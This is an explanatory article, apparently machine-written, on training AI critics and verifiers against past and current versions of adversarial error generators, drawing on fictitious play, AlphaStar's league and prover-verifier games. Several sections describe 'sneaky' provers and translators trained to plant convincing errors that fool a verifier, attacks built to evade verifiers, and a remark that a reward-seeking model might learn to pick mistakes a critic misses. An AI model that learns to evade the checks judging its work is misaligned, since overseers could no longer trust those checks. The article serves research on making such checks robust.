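# Training AI critics against past and current versions of an error generator

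## Critics, error generators and the problem of a changing opponent

In machine learning, a critic is a model trained to judge whether a piece of work, or a single step of it, contains an error. The work may be a computer program, a proof, or a language model's chain of reasoning. Researchers use critics to help human reviewers, to steer a model away from bad steps while it solves a problem, and to provide rewards for training other models. Critics are also called verifiers or detectors, and those that score each step of a solution are called process reward models.

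A critic learns from examples of mistakes. One source of examples is a second model, the error generator, which takes correct work and inserts a mistake. In the adversarial version, the generator is also trained. It is rewarded for mistakes the critic misses, so the examples get harder as the critic improves. The kinds of mistakes also change, and a critic trained only on the newest ones may get worse at catching earlier ones. Some researchers therefore keep training the critic against old versions of the generator, or on the errors those versions made.

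### Why researchers plant errors

Labelling real mistakes is slow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark every step of 200 solutions that leading models had written to olympiad-level problems. The 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about sixteen minutes each. Checking code is no quicker. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with several years of Python experience to review programs from ChatGPT, and the median critique took around fifty minutes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *SPC* that careful annotations of one model's mistakes may not suit its successors, which make different mistakes.

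Whoever plants an error knows where it is, so the error comes already labelled. McAleese and colleagues built most of their training data this way. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. When they later ranked critiques, they could check whether each one mentioned the known bug. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and training on that code produced worse critics. The team also asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, and it replaced that critic twice during the project, so people were already acting as an error generator against a changing critic.

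Machines can plant errors more cheaply, and they don't have to adapt to the critic. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) begin training a step-level critic on mathematical solutions into which they inject errors from a fixed list of types, including arithmetic slips.

Planted errors are not guaranteed to be realistic. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than the bugs models produce unprompted. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a more worrying result. A model trained on errors planted in its own reasoning learned to correct those errors but not the ones it made by itself, even though the planted errors covered the overall distribution of real ones. This finding does not transfer directly to critics, because correcting one's own work is a different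 task from judging someone else's, but it suggests that a high score on planted errors is weak evidence of performance on real ones.

### One round of the game

Chen and colleagues' Self-Play Critic (SPC) plays the adversarial game on single steps of mathematical solutions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) introduced APRM, which does the same. A round is the cycle in which the critic and the error generator each update. The two systems differ in detail, but their rounds have the same parts.

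The error generator rewrites steps from correct solutions. SPC picks a step at random from a solution that reached the right answer, while APRM takes steps from the reference solutions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. In SPC, the generator first chooses one of five kinds of error (a logical error, a calculation error, a misunderstood condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach), then reasons about how to alter the step.

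Each altered step is then checked without the critic, because the step may still be right, and training on it as a mistake would teach the critic to flag good work. A planted change is a valid error only if this independent check confirms that it makes the work wrong. Code is easy to check. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, count a bug as valid if the program still runs but fails at least one test. A line of mathematics has no test suite, so Chen and colleagues have a solver model finish the problem repeatedly from the original step and from the altered one. They keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75 percent of the time from the original and never from the altered step. Juneja and colleagues instead compare the altered step with the reference. It must stay close to the original in length, meaning and wording without copying it, and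 a program then checks such things as algebra, numerical values and units.

Both mathematical checks test correctness only indirectly. A capable solver may notice a mistake and recover from it, and SPC then discards a valid error. Comparison with a reference can instead treat a correct step as an error, because a step that takes a different route may not match the reference.

The critic then judges a mixture of valid errors and untouched steps. If it saw only errors, it could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Some critics do object to most steps. When Chen and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to judge human-labelled steps, it caught 85.2 percent of the wrong steps but accepted only 18.6 percent of the correct ones. A critic therefore needs two scores: a detection rate, which is the share of valid errors it flags, and a false alarm rate, which is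 the share of correct work it flags.

In both systems the critic receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator's rewards differ slightly.

| What the generator produced | Critic's verdict | Generator's reward in SPC | Generator's reward in APRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid error | Accepts it | +1 | +1 |
| A valid error | Flags it | −1 | 0 |
| A step that is still correct | No effect on the generator's reward | −1 | −1 |

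APRM treats a detected error as better than no error, while SPC penalises both alike. Before adversarial training, 21.5 percent of the SPC generator's edits made the solver fail, and two rounds of the full scheme raised this to 33.6 percent. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for harmless edits by leaving them out of the generator's negative examples, the figure dropped to 12.1 percent.

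Finally, reinforcement learning updates both models, making rewarded outputs more likely. APRM alternates between the models, training one for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen. SPC collects several thousand examples for each model before training on them. One such round raised the SPC critic's average score on ProcessBench, a human-labelled test of reasoning steps, from 70.8 to 76.8 percent.

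Similar games appear under other names. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a "sneaky" translator acts as the generator by writing a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and a verifier acts as the critic. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, have one model alternate between injecting bugs into software and repairing them. Repairing bugs is harder than criticism, but the bug injector has much the same incentives as an error generator.

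### How the planted errors change

Juneja and colleagues illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die whose faces carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double. If it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll. In the correct step, the die has two odd faces and four even ones, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3.

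At training step 500, the generator inserts a counting error. The altered solution lists only 1 and 3 as odd numbers but counts three, and it gives each case a probability of 1/2. A critic can catch this from the sentence alone. At step 1,000, the error is a misread rule. After an odd roll, the altered solution doubles every number on the die. The doubling is correct arithmetic, so the critic has to check the original problem to find the error.

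By step 3,000 the planted solution follows the rules properly. It finds that a 2 has probability 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one. Then it takes the plain average:

(2/6 + 1/6) / 2 = 1/4

But an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the two cases need different weights:

(1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9

Every calculation in the planted version is right, and a critic will accept it unless it knows how to combine conditional probabilities.

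One hand-picked problem doesn't show how common this progression is. In the last example, the generator also rewrites most of the solution, which seems inconsistent with APRM's limit on how far an altered step may depart from the original, unless the generator began from a later step than the one printed. In a broader measurement, Chen and colleagues found that a single frozen critic missed 20.6 percent of the generator's valid errors before adversarial training and 30.3 percent after two rounds.

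A critic that wasn't updated would fall behind a generator that keeps changing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites a verifier that went from rejecting 68 percent of wrong answers to rejecting 17 percent as the model producing them grew stronger. The obvious response is latest-only training, in which the critic learns only from the newest generator's errors.

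### What latest-only training may lose

The rewards above do not ensure that the critic at step 3,000 can still catch the kinds of errors it caught at step 500. Once the generator stops planting miscounts, for example, the critic earns no reward for detecting them. This can lead to three separate problems.

Forgetting occurs when a critic performs worse on errors from an earlier generator that it once handled well. After thousands of updates on misused probabilities, the critic might accept the miscount it used to flag. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes forgetting as a common failure in adversarial training. The model at risk in that paper is a discriminator, which is similar to a critic but learns to tell a model's answers from human ones. Juneja and colleagues include errors from past generators in APRM's training mixture to prevent forgetting, but their ablations remove other components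 and don't vary the mixture.

Cycling occurs when the two models return to earlier strategies without lasting improvement. The generator might switch from miscounts to misread rules, then switch back once the critic has learned to catch misread rules and forgotten how to catch miscounts. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, associate this behaviour with contests that resemble rock, paper, scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycling is easy to miss because each model can keep beating its newest opponent while neither improves overall. Forgetting makes cycling possible, but it can also happen without cycling. If the generator never returns to miscounts, the critic's weakness stays hidden until somebody's real work contains a miscount.

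Breadth is the variety of error types and difficulties in the critic's training data. A generator that has learned to plant unweighted averages might plant little else, so the critic would get no practice on wrong units or missing cases. The clearest examples come from code repair. When Wei and colleagues used plain instructions, the bugs collapsed into superficial one-line changes. Choi and colleagues found that their bugs drifted towards being difficult but unrealistic, and their model got better at repairing machine-made bugs but worse at repairing human-written ones. Neither group trained a critic, but the pressure on a generator to repeat whatever earns reward is the same.

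A critic's training can also lack some kinds of error from the start. Juneja and colleagues report that their critic accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose terms do not alternate one by one. They suspect that the generator struggled to produce errors of this sort. If so, the critic had never practised on these errors, rather than forgotten how to catch them, and training against older versions of the same generator would not have helped.

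### The opponent pool

The usual proposal against forgetting and cycling is to draw the critic's training data from an opponent pool, which stores past versions of the error generator or their errors. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) provides an engineering example of how this differs from training against only the latest opponent. In its "arms race" setting, each new controller trains only against the newest adversary, while in the alternative, the controller faces an adversary chosen at random in each training episode from a "zoo" of all earlier ones. O'Reilly and colleagues also list such archives among the accepted remedies for competing populations of programs.

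Training a critic against past versions of the generator requires several design choices, including what to store. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the generator at one point in its training, can insert new errors into new problems, but it has to be stored and run. Stored errors require less storage and compute and keep their labels, but the critic may memorise them. The sampling rule also matters, because sampling every past version equally could use much of the training on errors the critic already finds easy. The pool needs a size limit and a rule for what to drop when it is full. Each old error in a training batch takes the place of a new one, so experiments are needed to determine whether any of this beats training against only the latest version.

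## Why past opponents help: fictitious play, leagues and population-based training

The argument for an opponent pool comes from game theory and is older than machine learning. George Brown of the RAND Corporation wanted a practical way to compute how two opponents should play against each other. In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), he described a procedure in which each player keeps replying to everything the other has done so far. He published it in 1951 under the name fictitious play, and researchers later adapted it to poker and the video game StarCraft II.

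### Replying to the whole record

In fictitious play, two players meet in the same game again and again. Before each move, a player works out how often the opponent has made each choice and picks whatever would do best against those frequencies. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, writes the record as a running average. If y(t) holds the opponent's frequencies after t rounds and j is the opponent's next choice, then

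y(t + 1) = t/(t + 1) × y(t) + 1/(t + 1) × j

The second round makes up half of the record when it is added, while the hundredth makes up only one percent. Every round stays in the record and counts equally. Latest-only training is the opposite extreme, in which the newest choice replaces the whole record.

Brown conjectured that the procedure would solve the game. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved this for finite zero-sum games, in which each player has a limited number of choices and one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value, the average payoff each player can secure by choosing at random with the right probabilities. A pair of strategies that secures this value is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing alone. Robinson tracked the most the first player could earn against the second player's record, and the least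 the second player could concede against the first player's record. The value lies between these two, and she showed that the gap shrinks to zero.

Her proof works up from small games to larger ones. If every option is a best reply at some point in a long stretch of rounds, no option can have fallen far behind the others, which limits how large the gap can be. If some option is never a best reply, play during the stretch is the same as in a smaller game without that option, where the result already holds. Brown had the players take turns, as Berger points out, whereas most later authors have them move at the same time. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and she noticed that play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples when the players took turns.

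The theorem is about the players' records of past moves. A player's latest move is still a single choice, which may keep changing forever and can be a bad one. UCLA's *Approximating the Solution* gives an example in which the first player earns √2 if both players pick the first option, 1 if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. The value of this game is about 0.59 per round. An opponent who knows that the first player is using fictitious play can predict every move and hold the payoff to zero in every round, even while the first player's frequencies approach the equilibrium. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behavior for a wider family of learning rules. In two-player zero-sum games, the average over time reaches an equilibrium, but play at any one moment can keep circling.

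### Three types of error and one check

In a small game, the generator plants an error of type A, B or C, and the critic can check for only one type. The critic catches the error if it checks for the right type and misses it otherwise. In equilibrium, both models choose each type a third of the time, and the critic catches a third of the errors. If the generator favoured A, the critic could catch more errors by checking for A more often.

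Suppose first that each model responds only to the other's latest choice, and that ties go to the earlier letter. The generator plants A, so the critic learns to check for A. The generator moves to B, and the critic follows. The generator then returns to A, which the critic no longer checks for, and the cycle repeats forever. C never appears, so the critic never learns to look for it. With a different tie rule, the generator could cycle through all three types and plant each equally often, but the critic would still catch only the type planted last.

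Under fictitious play, the generator plants the type that the critic has checked for least often so far, and the critic then checks for the type that the generator has planted most often. With the same rule for ties, and A as the first error, the counts develop like this:

| Rounds played | Errors planted (A, B, C) | Checks made (A, B, C) | Best possible detection against the generator's record | Worst possible detection with the critic's record |
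|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 0% |
| 12 | 5, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 42% | 25% |
| 30 | 11, 9, 10 | 11, 8, 11 | 37% | 27% |
| 100 | 30, 37, 33 | 33, 36, 31 | 37% | 31% |

The last two columns show Robinson's two numbers, which approach 33 percent, though not steadily. The moves never settle. The generator plants C in rounds 4 to 7 and B in rounds 83 to 96, and its runs of the same error tend to get longer. In round 100 it plants C while the critic is checking for B.

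Convergence is slow even here. For a class of games that includes this one, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that the gap after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t if both players move at once and ties are broken in a fixed order. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin had conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every finite zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan showed in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) that it can be slower if each tie is broken unfavourably. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), Wang found a game with ten choices per player and no ties after the first step in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then showed in *Arbitrarily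 Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) that the polynomial rate can be arbitrarily slow. In their game with 76 choices per player, the gap shrinks as t^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

Mathematicians designed those games to converge slowly, and a critic's game may converge much faster. But critic training can be very short. Chen and colleagues measured their generator's progress over two rounds, and in the example above the generator has not yet planted C by round 3. If a pool helps within so few rounds, convergence to an equilibrium is unlikely to be the reason.

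### When the critic can check for everything

The cycle in this example depends on the rule that the critic may check for only one type of error. A language model reading a proof has no such restriction. If the critic can check for all three types at once without raising extra false alarms, it catches every error. Checking for all three is then a best reply to whatever the generator does, and the generator gains nothing by switching types, so neither model has an incentive to cycle.

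A real critic might still forget how to catch A while the generator plants only B, since the reward then does nothing to preserve that ability. Updates that improve detection of B may damage detection of A, because both depend on the same network. The training process causes this loss, since the game doesn't require a trade-off between the two.

Old errors help here because once A, B and C all appear in the training data, only a critic that checks for all three earns the full reward. This benefit doesn't depend on Robinson's theorem or on an adaptive opponent, and a fixed file of old errors could provide it. But in the one-check game, no critic can catch all three types, however much old data it trains on.

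### How a limit on false alarms restores the conflict

Real critics probably fall somewhere between these two cases, because looking harder for one type of error usually means flagging more correct work. Suppose that users will tolerate false alarms on 6 percent of correct steps. The critic can spend this whole allowance on one type of error and catch 90 percent of the errors of that type, or it can spend a third of the allowance on each type and catch 60 percent of all three. It catches nothing of a type that gets no allowance. (These numbers are invented.)

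A critic trained only on B should use its whole allowance on B. The generator will then switch to A, the critic will move its allowance there, and the cycle will repeat. A critic trained on equal numbers of A, B and C does best by dividing the allowance, because catching 60 percent of each type is better than catching 90 percent of one and none of the others. The generator then has no weakly guarded type to switch to. Unlike the critic in the one-check game, this critic does not have to choose at random, so a single checkpoint can hold the balanced strategy.

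The limit can be implicit. In SPC and APRM, the critic loses a point for each false alarm, so it has to be selective about which suspected errors it flags.

A falling score can therefore have different causes. If detection of B drops from 90 to 60 percent while detection of A and C rises from zero to 60, the limit on false alarms forced the trade. If detection of B drops from 60 to 20 percent and nothing else improves, the critic lost an ability it could have kept. One way to separate the causes is to train a fresh critic on all the error types together, under the same limit. If the fresh critic catches the new errors as well as the original does and the old ones much better, the original critic's loss was avoidable.

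The balanced strategy isn't always the most useful one either. If 80 percent of the mistakes in real work are of type A and 10 percent each are B and C, a critic that uses its whole allowance on A catches 72 percent of all mistakes, while the balanced critic catches 60 percent. Fictitious play leads towards protection against the worst mixture an opponent could choose. Ordinary authors don't choose their mistakes to evade a critic, but a model that earns reward from the critic's verdicts might learn to, so balance is more useful against such a model.

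### Fictitious self-play

Brown's procedure needs a list of every possible strategy and an exact best reply at each step, which is impractical for a game with many moves. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced both with learning. Each agent stores its experience against opponents and uses reinforcement learning on it to find an approximate best reply. It separately stores its own behaviour, from which it learns a model of its average strategy. Leslie and Collins (2006) had already shown that a generalised form of fictitious play converges in zero-sum games even with imperfect replies, if the errors fade over time.

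The 2015 system averaged an agent's play by counting how often the agent had taken each action in each situation, and it used no neural networks. Heinrich and colleagues tested it on simplified poker and measured exploitability, the amount that perfect opponents could win against the learned strategies. In one version of the last betting round of Texas hold'em, exploitability fell to 0.11 within 30 seconds, while a method that computed exact best replies still had an exploitability above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

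A year later, Heinrich and Silver (2016) used neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. Each agent has one network for its best reply and another that imitates its past best replies, and it follows the imitating network 90 percent of the time. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, exploitability fell to 0.06. In full-scale limit Texas hold'em, the system lost narrowly to the three best programs from a 2014 competition, by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for a player who always folds.

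Heinrich and Silver also tested DQN for comparison. This standard reinforcement learning method learns from a memory of past play, so in principle it also learns a best reply to its opponents' history. It did not approach an equilibrium in Leduc hold'em, even when they averaged its behaviour over time. They argue that DQN agents always act on their newest strategy, which makes the data narrow and highly correlated, whereas an average strategy changes slowly and gives the networks steadier data to learn from. An opponent pool may likewise help a critic by slowing the change in its training data, even if the underlying game has no cycle.

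The memory of an agent's own behaviour had to cover its whole history evenly. When Heinrich and Silver kept only a sliding window of recent behaviour, learning diverged. In a separate test with exact best replies, they gave each new strategy a constant weight instead of one that shrinks as 1/t, and exploitability seemed to level off.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues treat fictitious play and repeatedly responding to the latest opponent as special cases of one algorithm. Both methods train a learner against a mixture of the strategies found so far, but they choose the mixture differently.

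### The AlphaStar league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) built AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. They suggest playing against a mixture of all earlier strategies as one remedy for cycling (quoted in Inverse). Their league adds agents with different jobs to this mixture. As they train, the agents periodically add frozen copies of themselves to the league, where the copies remain available as opponents. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes who trains against whom. The last column of the table below gives the nearest equivalent for training a strong critic.

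| League member | Trains against | Nearest equivalent for a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | All past players and itself | The critic that developers intend to use |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | A generator trained only to evade the current critic |
| League exploiter | All past players | A generator trained to evade many stored critics |
| Frozen past player | Nobody, since it no longer learns | A stored checkpoint of a generator or critic |

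DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to a practice partner who tries to expose a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. An exploiter can therefore be useful even if it is a weak player overall. When the system adds a copy of an exploiter to the league, it can reset the exploiter to the supervised agent, an earlier version of the program that learned from human games. The exploiter may then find a different weakness instead of refining its attack on the previous one.

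AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top tier, and ranked above 99.8 percent of players. The ranking doesn't show how much each role in the league contributed. In game recordings that DeepMind released, Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar easily with some uncommon strategies, such as attacking early with cannons. A league prepares an agent for the strategies its members discover, and even a large league can miss well-known ones.

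### Population-based training

Population-based training also runs many models in parallel, but its purpose is to find good training settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. Each learner starts with its own learning rate and other settings, and the system scores all the learners at intervals. A learner with a poor score copies the weights and settings of a better one, then continues training after a slight change to the settings, for instance raising or lowering the learning rate by 20 percent. Settings can therefore change during a single run, so training doesn't have to restart for each new combination.

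Population-based training does not require learners to play against each other. Jaderberg and colleagues also used it for machine translation, where there is no opponent. When a weak learner copies a strong one, its own weights are lost unless someone saves them, so a population of twenty learners may contain twenty variants of one recent strategy. A critic trained against such a population of generators would see some variety, but it might never see the errors of an earlier stage again.

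A developer could combine the two ideas by running several critics with different shares of old errors in their training data and letting population-based training adjust the share. Scoring the critics fairly is difficult if each faces its own generator, because a critic with a weak generator will look strong. It would be better to compare them on a fixed set of human-labelled errors and correct work.

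### What carries over to critics

Robinson's theorem assumes a zero-sum game, but the rewards in SPC and APRM do not always sum to zero. When a generator makes a harmless edit, for example, it loses a point that the critic doesn't gain. The penalty for a harmless edit depends only on what the generator does, and the critic's reward on untouched steps depends only on what the critic does, so neither changes the other model's best reply. If every attempt counts equally, fictitious play would therefore proceed as it does in a zero-sum game. This might not hold for other reward schemes. Berger cites Lloyd Shapley's example of a non-zero-sum game with three choices per player, in which the frequencies never settle.

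A bigger gap is that fictitious play keeps a record for both players. A pool of past generators gives the critic a record to train against, but the generator still trains against the newest critic unless the system stores old critics too. This difference is enough to spoil the result in the one-check game. If the critic replies to the generator's whole record while the generator replies only to the critic's latest check, and ties go to the earlier letter as before, the generator plants A and B about equally often and never plants C. With ties broken at random, the generator would plant C again, but the theorem would still not guarantee a good outcome.

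The theorem also supports using the average of the past critics, whereas developers normally keep the newest one. Even if the newest critic was trained on errors from many past generators, it is only a best reply to that mixture, so in the one-check game it would look for one type of error and miss the other two. To use the average, a developer would have to pick a stored critic at random for each piece of work, or train another model to imitate the stored critics, as Heinrich and Silver did for their poker agents. If three stored critics each check for a different type, a random pick catches a third of the errors, but a majority vote catches none. Flagging whatever any of them flags catches every error, but it also adds up their false alarms. If a single critic can learn to handle all the types well, this problem mostly goes away, and the newest checkpoint is a reasonable choice.

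The league is designed for agents that can be both learners and opponents. A StarCraft agent can practise against a copy of itself, but a critic needs a generator to produce errors for it to catch. The problems that the generator edits also matter. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a training method for competitive games that keeps a separate list of environments for each stored opponent. Each list contains environments in which the learner does badly against that opponent, because difficulty depends on the combination of the two. Similarly, an old generator's errors may be easy to catch in algebra problems but still hard to catch in geometry problems.

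StarCraft's rules determine who won each game, so a frozen player remains a valid opponent. A frozen generator needs more supervision because every edit it makes on a new problem must still pass the validity check, even if its past edits passed reliably. If the check wrongly passes a harmless edit as an error and the edit enters the pool, the critic trains on that mistake each time the example comes up. Developers who improve the check during training would need to rerun it on the errors already in the pool.

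## How existing systems build the critic's training mixture

Four published systems train a critic, or a similar model, on material from both past and current opponents. The earliest is a game that OpenAI used to make solutions easier to check, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* revised that game in 2026. The other two are APRM, from Juneja and colleagues, and VARL, the training method in *Right in the Right Way*.

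| System | What it stores | Balance of old and new | Critic's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Not reported | Equal share for every earlier round | Restart each round |
| Decoupled version | Solutions | Each round counts twice as much as the one before | Restart each round |
| APRM | Not reported | Not reported | Continue |
| VARL | Answers | Half recent, half from the whole history | Continue |

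None of their main experiments varies only the amount of old material, so nobody has shown that one mixture is better than another. The procedures below are examples to copy or adapt.

### OpenAI's prover-verifier game

The prover in this game writes whole solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier scores them. The prover is a single model prompted to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier is the critic, and the sneaky prover is the error generator, although it writes a flawed solution from scratch instead of altering a correct one.

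Kirchner and colleagues first split the training problems in half, so that the verifier and the prover never trained on the same problem. Each round then went as follows:

1. Take a fresh copy of the verifier's starting model. Only the training data change from round to round.
2. Collect a fixed number of solutions for each of the verifier's problems. In round 0 they all come from the base prover, which has not yet played the game. In later rounds, solutions from earlier rounds' provers replace some of these, with the same share for every earlier round.
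3. Balance each prover's contribution, so that half of its solutions reach the right answer and half do not.
4. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. The amount of training is the same in every round.
5. Take a fresh copy of the base prover and train it against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. In the main run, this phase stopped when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones.
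6. Add the trained prover to the sources for the next round.

The team tuned the share for each earlier round but did not publish it. If the share were 20 percent and the verifier trained on ten solutions per problem, the base prover would supply eight of them in round 1 and the round 0 prover would supply two. In round 3, the base prover would supply four and the three trained provers would supply two each.

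Balancing correct and wrong solutions separately for each prover makes it harder for the verifier to judge a solution by its source. If old provers supplied only wrong solutions, the verifier could learn to recognise their style instead of finding their mistakes. Some of this problem remains, because a prover's correct solutions come mostly from its helpful role and its wrong ones mostly from its sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess the role from the text. It could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last.

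When the prover had a stricter reward, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit its role, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart. The sneaky prover also did not take consistently longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. The team suspects that the verifier was learning to recognise the roles' styles. Anyone building a critic's mixture could run the same test with little compute, by checking whether a tiny model can separate the planted errors from the correct work.

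To measure robustness, the team trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with a helpful one, and counted the steps each needed to fool a given round's verifier. One attack used the game's own reward, another the stricter reward, and a third maximised the verifier's score. The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, but the outcome depended on the verifier's size, measured by pretraining compute.

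| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Outcome over the rounds |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Attacks with the game's reward and with the verifier's score still succeeded until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust |

Every verifier of a given size starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, so the gains in robustness almost certainly come from the data. Training on solutions from trained provers therefore seems to make verifiers more robust than training on the base prover's solutions alone. It is unclear whether the older trained provers help, because the round 4 verifier learned from the provers of rounds 0 to 3 and the team did not train a matching verifier without those of rounds 0 to 2.

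Kirchner and colleagues chose the share used in the mixture by checking whether robustness rose across rounds for the 1/1,000 verifier, then reused it at the other sizes. Some of the rise at 1/1,000 may therefore reflect this selection. The failures at the smallest and largest sizes may partly reflect a share that did not suit those verifiers, and Kirchner and colleagues say that poor settings could be the cause. Their appendices include no comparison of mixtures and no test of whether a late verifier still catches an early prover's mistakes, since the accuracy tests pair each verifier with the prover from its own round.

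One variant also collects errors from the middle of each round. The prover has no assigned role and earns the verifier's score whether its solution is right or wrong. Once fewer than 20 percent of its solutions are correct, the team samples solutions from every checkpoint saved during the round and adds them to the next verifier's training data, which can then include errors the prover later abandoned. Verifiers generally resisted the prover for longer in later rounds of this variant, but they became more resistant to the other two attacks only some of the time. Because the variant changes both the reward and the sampling, it is unclear whether the extra checkpoints made a difference.

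### The decoupled version

In OpenAI's game, one model has to both solve the problem and explain it clearly, which lowers its accuracy. In the decoupled game, a separate, fixed model solves the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution in either a faithful or a sneaky role. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translations were right 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver alone.

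All the models being trained still restart from their base versions in every round. The verifier again learns from every round so far, but each round has twice the weight of the one before. After round t, the share of round i is

2^i / (2^(t+1) − 1)

After round 2, the untrained translators of round 0 supply 14 percent of the mixture, round 1 supplies 29 percent and round 2 supplies 57 percent. After round 8, the newest translators still supply about half, but the untrained ones supply one solution in 511. The verifier's training data covers about 8,000 problems with 16 solver solutions each, so roughly 250 of the 128,000 sneaky solutions in each pass through the data would come from round 0. If all rounds had equal shares, round 0 would supply about 14,000. The system saves the output of every round, so it only has to run the newest translators.

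The paper's sample problem illustrates what such a mixture contains. The task is to find how many books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. The correct answer is 168. The untrained sneaky translator writes a muddled correction of its own working and answers 210. By round 8, it makes a mistake that a hurried student could easily make, calculating the second day's 126 loans and giving that as the answer.

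The faithful translator's solution from round 8 skips a step too. Its last calculation also gives 126, but it then states the answer as 168 without doing the addition. The game counts this solution as correct because it checks only the final answer, so the verifier learns to accept a missing step. That may not matter for a verifier that predicts whether answers are right, but a critic that judges individual steps would be learning from a wrong label.

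The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in round 2 than in round 1, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The paper does not compare the doubling rule with equal shares. Its reproduction of OpenAI's game ended at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score within eight passes through the data. A pool stops growing at that point because the generator has no new successful errors to add.

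### APRM's half-and-half mixture

APRM never resets its critic's weights during training. Half of the steps the critic judges are unaltered steps from reference solutions, and the other half are errors produced by current and past versions of the generator.

The paper lists the learning rate, the batch size and many other settings, but it does not report how the error half of the training mixture divides between current and past versions of the generator, the size of the pool, or the rule for sampling from it. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess these details.

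These choices could make a large difference, because the two models alternate every five updates. If the run's 5,000 steps include updates to both models, the generator has about 500 turns, and its versions from neighbouring turns are probably almost identical. Training on a pool of the last ten versions would then be much like training on only the latest one. A pool spread over the whole run would mix the miscounts from step 500 with the unweighted averages from step 3,000. In OpenAI's game, each prover starts afresh and trains against a different verifier, often for thousands of steps, so even neighbouring rounds may produce quite different errors.

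Juneja and colleagues tested the finished critic, APRM, by letting it guide other models, which could try each step of a solution up to five times. They compared it with ReST-MCTS, the strongest other trained critic. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, APRM led by 73.0 to 68.3 percent on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the two tied at 91.0 percent on MATH500. With the smaller Gemma-3-12B, APRM was ahead on JEEBench (53.1 to 50.7) but behind on MATH500 (80.0 to 81.4). They report an average lead of 3.4 percentage points across four solvers and five benchmarks, but their averages do not match their individual scores, which give a lead of about 2.3 points when averaged without weighting.

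Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8 percent on MATH500 when trained with the APRM critic's scores as rewards, compared with 80.0 percent when rewarded only for correct final answers.

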